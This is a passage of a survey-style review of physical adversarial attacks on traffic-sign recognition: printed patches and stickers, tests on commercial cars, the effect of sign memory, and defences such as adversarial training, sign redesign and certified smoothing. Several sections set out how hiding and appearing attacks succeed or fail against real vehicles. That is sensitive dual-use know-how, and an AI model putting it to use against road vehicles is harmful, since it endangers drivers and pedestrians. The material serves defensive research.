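### Patches in real road photographs

A few printed signs can't represent the variety of real roads, and most larger tests simply paste a patch onto a picture. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they used its outline to calculate how a flat patch on its surface would tilt and stretch in the photograph. They also estimated the lighting by comparing the photographed sign with a clean drawing of it. The program then changes every brightness value P in the patch to

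αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the overall brightness. On a shaded sign with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, black (0) becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.5, so the patch loses 60% of its contrast. To choose the most realistic method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with rendered ones.

The attacker has full knowledge of the detector but makes only one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs, because a patch that works on every stop sign is more dangerous than one made for a single photograph. The table shows how many signs three detectors failed to report correctly.

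| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the smallest patch would cover about 9% of the face and the largest pair of patches about 37%. Hingun and colleagues included that pair because it is close in size to the patterns in earlier attacks, and they argue that those attacks succeeded largely because the patterns were so big.

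They then repeated the attack in the usual simulated way, with one drawn sign of each shape pasted onto various backgrounds. The smallest patch defeated Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of the drawn signs it could otherwise detect, but on only 39.2% of the real ones. For YOLOF the figures were 88.6% and 38.9%. The sign types that were easiest to attack in the drawings were often not the easiest in the photographs, so scaling down the older results would not correct them. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack's success by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, more than simplifying the geometry did.

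Detectors that Hingun and colleagues had trained on patched images were even more resistant. The smallest patch raised the trained Faster R-CNN's failure rate only from 3.1% to 3.8%. But the largest pair of patches still made the trained YOLOF fail on 57.7% of signs, and the trained DINO did better with patches than without, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognize them. Making a separate patch for every sign raised the attack's success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. Hingun and colleagues call their conclusion about these detectors tentative. All of REAP's figures depend on the attacks tried, and an attacker with more than five photographs of each type of sign might do better.

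Other researchers have also had trouble repeating published attacks. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested GRAPHITE, an attack with public code that trims a pattern to a small patch and optimises it over random transformations. Their version fooled a sign classifier under 75.4% of the transformations used to train the attack but only 55.0% of a different set. In another test, a strong change of perspective cut its success from 70% to 23%. When they stuck paper patches on a real stop sign in the laboratory, a slight movement of the camera could determine whether the attack worked. They never found a reliable way to make robust patches. The project was short and tested only one attack, so it shows only that such attacks take skill and time, which a determined attacker may have.

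### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested the sceptical view on commercial cars. Of the printed hiding and appearing attacks they reviewed, only two had been tested on a commercial vehicle, each on a single model. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't disclose which four they used and call them C1 to C4. C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both, which makes five pairings of car and sign type.

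Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had transferred between research models in physical tests. These were the detector version of RP2, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues, who had reported success on one unnamed commercial car. None of the attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original teams. On the original target models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on cars.

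The researchers computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the stop sign before the car passed it, or didn't show the 25 mph limit as the car passed. The dashboard showed unaltered signs correctly in every run.

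| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The RP2 attack used Faster R-CNN as its substitute model, and the Zhao attack used YOLO v5. Both failed when the substitute models were exchanged. The published transfer rates did not predict the outcome, since the attack with the highest rate failed on every car and the one with the lowest succeeded on C2. Maps can't explain the failures, because the sign had just been put up on a car park roof and was not on any map.

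These are the best data available on the question, but they are limited. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of twenty, so a single failed combination is weak evidence of resistance. The case for resistance depends on how many combinations failed, and the combinations aren't independent because they involve only four cars and a dozen printed patterns. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 12 combinations for stop signs and none of 18 for speed limits, so the overall figure understates how vulnerable stop signs were. The original papers counted frames in which a research model failed, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign in a working car, so the comparison with 51.6% reflects changes in both the system and the measure.

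They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They got that figure by adding up all sales of the five brands on the list, although they never tested one of the five and a brand's other models may use different software. The tests also don't cover rain, dusk or normal road speeds.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars, unlike research models, use spatial memorization, meaning that they remember a sign and where it stood. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the empty spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until then. C1 showed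 no spatial memorization.

This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a pattern works in every frame during the second half of an approach and in none during the first. It succeeds in 50% of frames, but it always fails as a hiding attack because the car stores the sign in the first half and keeps displaying it. The same pattern always succeeds as an appearing attack, because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

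To estimate the effect on published attacks, Wang and colleagues divide the approach, of length d, into n stretches and measure the attack's per-frame success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ. A car travelling at speed v that needs t seconds to store a sign has about m = d/(vt) opportunities to do so. A hiding attack must succeed at every opportunity, so its chance of success is a product:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

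An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every opportunity:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With five opportunities and a per-frame rate of 50% throughout, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

By the same formula, a car resists patterns better in a slow test. If storing a sign takes one second, a car has about 22 opportunities over 50 metres at 5 mph but fewer than 4 at 30 mph. A pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time at each opportunity would prevent the car from storing it in 9% of drives at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road. However, the estimate is very sensitive to t. If storing a sign takes a tenth of a second, the figure at 30 mph drops to 2%. The experiment showed only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged their results over values from 0.05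 to 1 second and speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

The researchers reprinted the stop-sign attacks, measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and applied the formula. The transfer figures are averages over six other research models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
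| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 shows how weakness over one range of distances ruins a hiding attack. Its pattern worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average transfer rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% on the cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the cars' resistance.

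Their results complicate that explanation. C1 had no such memory and still withstood all six stop-sign patterns, while C2, the only car the patterns fooled, had it. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps just that its model differed from the two substitute models.

SysHA may also understate the danger of an attack. It treats the opportunities as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one moment is likely to fool it at the next, when the picture has hardly changed. It also counts an attack as failed if the car detects the stop sign at any point before passing it. RP2's white-box pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame until the camera was within 20 metres, which is about the braking distance at 60 km/h. Detecting the sign within that distance would count as a failed attack but might not prevent an accident.

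### Appearing attacks and better-informed attackers

Memory gives no such protection against false signs. Zhao and colleagues' white-box appearing attack had only about a third of the per-frame success of their hiding attack, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it succeeds in 87.6% of drives, compared with 45.1% for hiding. In the transfer setting, the figures are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. Even crude patterns do well by this measure. Nesting one pattern inside another raised RP2's per-frame rate by 22 percentage points, but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. False signs are also harder to defend against, because a single lapse may let one in, while a hiding attack can be defeated by one correct detection.

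Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on their cars, so these figures were predictions. A later test on commercial vehicles agrees with them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model, and reports trials on production cars from two leading brands. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove each car past the printed pattern ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the dashboard or central screen showed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. Two cars in good weather are a small sample, as were the four that Wang and colleagues tested, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general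 claim that working cars resist printed patterns. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that cars often resist patterns meant to hide a sign and made without access to the car.

The attacker's lack of access matters as much as the type of attack. A failed transfer attack shows that one pattern, made on one substitute model, didn't work on one car. It doesn't show how well an attacker could do after extracting the car's model, or after testing many patterns on the same car and keeping the best. The 6.67% average applies to an attacker who picks a pattern at random without testing it. An attacker targeting C2 could have tried all six stop-sign patterns and kept the two that worked every time. Wang and colleagues took little more than two hours to test each car, at three runs per sign.

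## The case for training and testing against simulated attacks

Tests on finished cars come too late to help the engineers who train the models. Engineers can instead generate attacks in software, train the network on them and count how many signs it still misreads under new attacks. Wu and colleagues built their defence against physical attacks this way. The method can be used on a network of any size, as long as its gradients can be calculated, and it requires no extra computation in the car, which still runs one network once per image.

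Defending against simulated attacks adds a moderate amount of computation, during training. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, needed about eight hours on one graphics processor to train a classifier of seven signs to resist stickers. They also used α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, to try to prove that two of their classifiers withstood small pixel changes. For one network, the program ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes. For the other, it could not prove any image safe within the ten minutes allowed for each. Results like these explain much of the appeal of simulated attacks, although some researchers avoid the problem by designing defences whose robustness can be proved.

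### Putting the attacker inside the training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss L, a measure of error, on labelled images. Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues framed it in 2018, lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has done the most damage possible:

min_θ E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network, and δ is any change that the threat model allows. For a printed pattern, the random viewing conditions t go inside the attacker's search:

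min_θ E[ max_δ E_t[ L( f_θ( t(x + δ) ), y ) ] ]

The inner part uses EOT to find patterns that cause any error, rather than one chosen wrong sign. After a fixed number of EOT steps, the program adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. It then repeats the process with new patterns, because the old ones were made for the old weights. With ten EOT steps, each weight update takes roughly eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training.

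In the second formula, the average over views is inside the search, so the attacker must choose one pattern before knowing the view, as someone printing a sticker must. If the average is moved outside the search, the attacker can make a new pattern for every view, which is at least as strong an attack. In the earlier example with two viewpoints, the best single pattern scored 2 from each, while a separate pattern for each viewpoint would score 4. Wu and colleagues, and later Shua and colleagues, computed a separate attack for each image, so they trained their networks against an attacker with more freedom than a real one.

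The weak point is the "max", because a gradient search finds a harmful pattern but not necessarily the worst one. A network can learn to resist the patterns the search tends to produce and still be vulnerable to others. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) points to earlier networks that had adapted to a crude single-step attack and failed under more accurate tests.

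### Training on rectangles

When Wu and colleagues began their work, adversarial training mostly prepared networks for faint changes spread over the whole image. A common training limit is 8/255 per colour value, which rules out any bold sticker. They found that neither this training nor randomized smoothing helped much against three well-known physical attacks: stickers on stop signs, patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and a printed patch.

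Wu and colleagues therefore changed the inner search to a rectangular occlusion attack, which places a plain rectangle at many positions in the image, keeps the position that raises the loss most and then optimises the colours inside it. A faster version first uses the gradient to shortlist positions. Networks trained on these images were highly robust to the stop-sign stickers, even though the stickers consisted of several strips and the training had used only a single rectangle. Wu and colleagues presented this as the first effective general defence against physical attacks of this type.

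Shua and colleagues later tested the same training method against a stronger attack. They used it to train ResNet-18, a standard network, on seven German-style signs. They first attacked the network with stickers in the positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published for stop signs. This attack did badly, perhaps because none of the seven signs was a stop sign. Since the failure of a weak attack doesn't show that a network is robust, they then built a stronger one with four square stickers, which can be any colours and are each placed where they raise the loss most. This attack was more effective than every other attack they tried, including the one used in training.

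With stickers covering about 5% of the image, the network read 67.5% of signs correctly, compared with 95.8% without stickers. Occlusion training therefore kept a good part of its benefit under an adaptive attack. However, the result depends on the network. The smaller MobileNet read only 45.3% of signs correctly under the same attack, and training a third network, VGG, failed altogether. The benefit was also limited for Hingun and colleagues' detectors, which training on patches protected well against small patches but much less against large ones.

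### Changing the signs as well as the network

An attacker has an easier task when two signs look alike to the network. Road authorities decide what signs look like, so Shua and colleagues added the design of the signs, S, to the quantities that training can change:

min_{S,θ} E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The images x now depend on S. The program redraws each sign, pastes it into photographs of Austrian roads and applies random blur, noise, darkening and similar effects. The viewing conditions are sampled, so the attacker does not search over them. Only the symbol and its colour may change, because the shape and red border of each sign carry meaning for drivers.

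Shua and colleagues collected five alternative symbols for each sign, such as different drawings of a bicycle, trained networks on each and kept the symbol that gave the highest accuracy under attack. They then used gradients to optimise the colours while training the network. If they had trained the network first, it would have become most robust with the initial colours, and changing the colours alone could not have improved its robustness.

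The experiments cover two threat models separately. Both assume a white-box attacker who succeeds if the sign is misread in any way. The digital attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, and the physical attacker may use four stickers. The table gives accuracy under attack for adversarially trained models.

| Network | Attack | Standard signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Small pixel changes | 49.3% | 74.4% |
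| MobileNet | Small pixel changes | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| VGG | Small pixel changes | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Four stickers | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet | Four stickers | 45.3% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on unattacked signs rose too, by 1.3 to 5.6 percentage points for ResNet-18. Colour contributed more than the choice of symbol, but only when the program optimised the colours. Random colours, or seven colours chosen to be as far apart as possible, did worse than new symbols in the standard colours.

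People must also be able to read the redesigned signs, so Shua and colleagues analysed the answers of 108 participants, each of whom identified 14 signs in a multiple-choice test. Average accuracy was 94% for the standard signs, 93% for those designed against stickers and 90% for those designed against small pixel changes. Only the difference between 94% and 90% was statistically significant. Participants saw a key to all seven signs beforehand and weren't driving, so the test is weak evidence of how quickly a driver would understand an unfamiliar red or blue symbol at speed. Shua and colleagues leave the effect of colour blindness to future work.

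These gains are among the better tested for an empirical defence, because the attacker had full access to the final network and worked directly on the new signs. But every attack was run on image files. Shua and colleagues argue that printing errors could only weaken an attack, which would make their figures a lower bound on robustness in the physical world. This holds only for the attacks they ran, since a stronger attack could lower the figures. The images also come from only 14 roadside scenes, four of which were reserved for testing.

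Shua and colleagues acknowledge that the approach isn't ready for use, having covered only seven signs when GTSRB alone has 43 classes. Their tests also don't address the transition to new signs. A country can't replace all its signs overnight, so for years a car would have to read both designs, and the old signs would be as easy to attack as before.

A cheaper option is to leave the sign unchanged and add a border that helps the network recognise it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that tested commercial cars, optimised such borders in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* to make a network more certain of the correct class. They printed borders for three signs on a campus and photographed each sign from nine positions. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the border raised the number of correct readings from one to four for a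 speed limit, from four to six for no entry and from three to seven for a sign meaning straight ahead or left. In their main experiments, they report no attack designed to counter the border. The method may also help attackers, because its first step produces a border that the network recognises as the intended class even with no sign inside, and someone could put that border around a different sign.

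### Training without any attacks

Adversarial training prepares a network for the attacks covered by its inner search, so a network trained on rectangles may be no better at handling shadows. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026) introduces LAMDA, a method that tries to avoid this problem by using no attacks in training. It builds on the observation that models trained on both pictures and text cope well with unfamiliar attacks. These models are too large to recognize signs in real time in a car, so LAMDA uses them only to guide the training of a smaller network.

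First, a vision-language model describes the appearance of each type of sign, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model turns these descriptions and the names of the signs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Averaging gives each class one embedding for its description and one for its name, and both stay fixed from then on.

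The network trains on ordinary labelled images with two additional losses:

L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the usual classification loss. For L_align, a small add-on network converts the image's internal features into the same kind of embedding as the text. The score for each class is the similarity between this embedding and the class's description, divided by a constant called the temperature. If an image has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct description and 0.6 to the only other one, and the temperature is 0.1, the scores are 8 and 6, which give the correct sign a probability of 88%. Training raises that probability, which draws the features towards the correct description and away from the other.

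L_proto sets a higher target for classes whose names resemble the correct one. Mistaking a "speed limit 50" sign for "speed limit 60" therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "no entry", whereas normal training counts all wrong answers as equally wrong. After training, the add-on network and the text embeddings are no longer needed, and the car would run an ordinary classifier.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained four types of network on GTSRB and on 16 classes from LISA, then tested them with simulated shadows, patches of bright light and the RP2 stickers described earlier. The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight combinations of network and dataset, first with ordinary training and then with LAMDA at λ = μ = 1.

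| Dataset and network | Bright light | Shadow | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 75.8% → 79.4% | 61.4% → 73.9% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 71.1% → 75.4% | 68.1% → 76.3% | 58.9% → 60.8% |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 42.3% → 55.5% | 58.4% → 64.8% | 56.8% → 64.6% |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.3% → 44.7% | 60.2% → 70.3% | 43.6% → 46.5% |

The comparison covered LAMDA and nine other methods. Three of the nine alter training (softened labels, added blur or noise, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network). Four filter the image by JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, median filtering or contrast adjustment. The remaining two classify randomly resized or noisy copies. LAMDA was the only method that improved accuracy under every attack on all eight combinations, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered signs in only one, by 0.2 points. JPEG compression gained more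 than LAMDA against the stickers on the first network in the table (8.7 points compared with 4.4), but lost 11.8 points against shadows.

This list omits adversarial training because MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared only methods that use clean training images. Their results therefore can't show whether LAMDA does better than occlusion training. The noisy-copy method's poor results are also less informative than they look, because the comparison added noise only at test time, to networks that had not been trained to handle it. On one LISA network, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 72 points.

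The LAMDA networks' accuracy on unaltered GTSRB signs needs independent replication. All four reach 99.99%, although they ranged from 96.0% to 99.5% with ordinary training. On the official test set, 99.99% would mean about one error in 12,630 images, far fewer than the best network in the 2011 competition made.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues have not tested LAMDA against an adaptive attack, which they leave to future work. They computed all the attack images on two other classifiers and showed the same images to every network. This is a transfer attack, and a network can resist it just by differing from the one used to compute the images. A control experiment suggests that the language does help. Embeddings of irrelevant text lowered accuracy under shadows by 6.4 points, while the real descriptions and names raised it by 12.5. But LAMDA produces an ordinary network with ordinary gradients,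 so nothing in its design would hinder an attacker who had a copy.

They also stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real sign for a speed limit of 35 and photographed it from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. Across the four types of network, ordinary training gave 6 correct readings out of 16 and LAMDA gave 12. The test used only one sign, and even 4.6 metres is far too short a distance for a moving car.

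Training on simulated attacks can also improve road safety when there is no attacker. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents an attack that imitates natural damage to signs, and reports that networks trained on the imitations became better at reading signs with real damage. The result doesn't show how the trained networks would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

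The history of earlier defences is the strongest reason to distrust an untested one. Random transformation looked promising in 2017, when a method that randomly resizes and pads each image came second in an international competition for defences. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, its developers had not tested it against an attacker who knew the transformations. MohajerAnsari and colleagues include the same method among the nine defences they compare with LAMDA.

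Expectation over Transformation (EOT) defeats defences that randomly transform the input by including their transformations among those it averages over. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains. The attacker only needs to know how the defence draws its transformations, not which ones it will draw next.

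*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) as a defence developed in response to EOT. BaRT randomly picks several transformations from a large collection and applies them in random order. Choosing 5 out of 30 gives more than 17 million sequences, even before varying the strength of each transformation. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that BaRT's developers tested it against an adaptive attack, which combined EOT with a method for handling steps that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. They reported robust accuracy 24 times as high as that of earlier defences.

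The adaptive test was poor. It took gradients through small networks meant to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that each output pixel of these networks can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much farther, so the networks couldn't imitate cropping. The team rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 88.1% without an attack and 52.3% under the original type of attack. It dropped to 36.5% when the attacker treated the transformations as doing nothing, and to 25.2% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed.

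Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest version of this defense. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced those without usable gradients, and used an automatic search to find the settings that best resisted attack. How well the defense worked depended almost entirely on the attacker.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with EOT | 85.5% |
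| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| The team's improved attack | 6.3% |

Standard EOT does badly here because its gradients are noisy. Each random transformation produces a different direction, so averaging a few samples gives only a rough estimate of the best one. The improved attack averages the network's scores over several transformed copies before computing the loss, and gives more weight to parts of the gradient that tend to be consistent across the copies. It also keeps part of its direction from earlier steps, so that random errors cancel out. Without this last change, the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%.

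Under idealised conditions, the attack's remaining error after T steps is proportional to

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in the gradients. Randomness in the defence raises σ. If σ doubles, the attacker needs up to four times as many steps to reach the same result. That is a real cost, and the improved attack took more than a thousand steps to reach its full effect. But someone making a sticker has to pay it only once, at home, before printing.

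The same computational burden is a serious obstacle for the defender, who must run the attack repeatedly during training. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence against 50 steps of the improved attack, five times the usual number, but raised its accuracy under the full attack only from 6.3% to 8.7%. Training against a thousand steps would have taken too much computation. Ordinary adversarial training, with no random transformations, gave 37.1% accuracy under attack on the same photographs, but lower accuracy (78.3%) on unattacked ones. These results are stronger evidence against randomness as a defence than against adversarial training, though the experiments tested small pixel changes to everyday photographs rather than stickers on signs.

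## The case for proving robustness to viewpoint and lighting

The random defences that Sitawarin and colleagues broke had no proof of robustness. Nobody could calculate how far an attacker would have to alter an image to change its label, so researchers could only test the defences by attacking them. Randomized smoothing makes a proof possible by using randomness that is simple enough to calculate with. Other methods use no randomness and compute limits on the value each pixel can take as the camera turns or the light changes.

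Both approaches have produced certificates for changes such as rotation, scaling, brightness and small camera movements. Some also allow for small pixel changes, but otherwise the certificates cover only an unaltered sign seen from a different position or in different light. Under this threat model, an attacker can choose the angle or brightness within a range but cannot touch the sign.

Changes in viewpoint and lighting cause errors even without an attacker. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy under a shift from dark to bright photographs of the ten largest GTSRB classes. Training with artificially brightened images improved accuracy by 10% to 20%, but this gives no guarantee for any particular image.

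### Randomized smoothing

Most of the certificates based on random voting go back to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method takes any classifier f, makes many copies of the image x with random noise in every pixel, and lets f classify each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the most votes:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c )

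The noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. The proof uses only the vote shares, so f can be a network of any size or design.

Suppose there are only two classes, and f gives the correct one for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker now changes the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Copies at the far end in that direction become more common. The attacker therefore gains most if all of f's errors lie at that end, beyond a flat boundary. Before the attack, a share p of the noise falls short of this boundary, so it must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normally distributed values fall. After the attack, the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖, the L2 size of the change, and the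 correct class keeps a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A change of size 1 would leave the correct class with at least about 63% of the votes. No classifier with the same p would lose more votes than this, so the guarantee holds regardless of how f works inside. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

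The program has to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p. Because this limit is based on samples, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the correct label, the lower limit for p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the radius would be 1.5σ, so using a thousand times as many copies makes it only two and a half times as large.

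Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Classifying an ImageNet photograph without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, which is still too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second, at least on the graphics processor used in these 2019 tests.

More noise allows larger certified radii, but it also lowers accuracy by hiding the details that distinguish one class from another. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of unattacked images correctly. For a radius of 3, those figures were 12% and 44%.

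*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses the certified radius in a driving system. The attacker alters the camera frame to make the system set an unsafely high speed, and the certificate limits the labels that an attack within the radius could produce. Under a standard attack on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, smoothing reduced a measure of the system's instability from 200 to 6.36.

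However, pixel noise is poorly suited to changes in lighting. In a 32-by-32 colour image, brightening every value by just 0.021 produces an L2 change of 1.16, the whole radius in the example. The bold 5-by-5 sticker described earlier is also far outside that radius, with an L2 size of about 8.7.

### Voting over brightness and blur

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, replaced the pixel noise with random versions of the change they wanted to cover. For brightness, the program makes each copy lighter or darker by a random amount, the same for every pixel, with standard deviation τ. If the light then changes by some amount a, the random amounts are centred on a instead of zero. The earlier calculation applies again, now with a single number in place of thousands of pixels, and the certificate covers brightness changes of up to

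τ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With τ = 0.4, a vote share of 84% is enough to certify every change of up to 0.4 in either direction. The largest of these changes has an L2 norm of about 22 in pixel space, roughly 19 times the radius in the previous example. The certificate can include such large changes because it covers only uniform changes in brightness.

The proof depends on two brightness changes in a row being equal to a single change, (x + a) + b = x + (a + b). Li and colleagues call transformations that combine in this way resolvable. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared radii of two successive blurs add up. Since blur can only increase, they draw its random amounts from an exponential distribution, which gives larger certified ranges than a normal distribution. Contrast changes and whole-pixel shifts are also resolvable, as is the combination of all four transformations. On CIFAR-10, they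 certified 58.2% of images against simultaneous slight blur, shifts of up to 5 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 10%.

The brightness rule doesn't hold exactly for real cameras, because a pixel value can't exceed 1. Suppose a yellow area has a value of 0.7 in one colour channel and a white area 0.9. Brightening both by 0.4 gives 1.1 and 1.3, but the camera records both as 1, and darkening the picture afterwards can't restore the difference. Li and colleagues certify pure brightness changes without this cut-off, so their certificates don't cover overexposure of the kind that washed out the yellow centre of the right-of-way sign in the GTSRB competition. They also don't cover a shadow across half the sign, because it darkens only some pixels.

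### Rotation and scaling

When software rotates a picture, the new pixels don't line up with the old ones, so the software calculates each new value from the nearest old ones. This interpolation blurs the picture slightly and means that two small changes no longer equal one larger change. For example, shifting the four-pixel row 0, 1, 0, 0, which has one white pixel, to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The L2 distance between the two results is 0.61, although the total movement is the same. Likewise, rotating a picture twice by 15° gives a different result from rotating it once by 30°.

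Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first ignored the interpolation error and classified each image by a vote over random rotations of it. When an attacker picked the worst of 100 random rotations within 30° on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with the vote and 26% without it. But the interpolation error invalidates the proof, so the defence was only empirical.

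Adding a second vote inside the first restores the proof. For each random angle, the program also classifies many copies of the rotated image with pixel noise added. If the radius of this inner vote exceeds the largest possible interpolation error, the error can't change the inner vote's result, and the outer vote works as if rotations combined perfectly. With 200 angles and 15,000 noisy copies for each, one CIFAR-10 image took about three million runs of the network and 351 seconds. The certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° was 25%.

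Li and colleagues avoid nesting by voting over pixel noise alone. They divide the range of angles into small steps, rotate the image to each one and calculate the radius there. They must then show that the image at every angle in between is within that radius of the image at a neighbouring step. For CIFAR-10, they used 556 angles and checked 200 points in each gap. They used a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the pixels can change as the image rotates, to bound the differences between those points. They handle scaling the same way.

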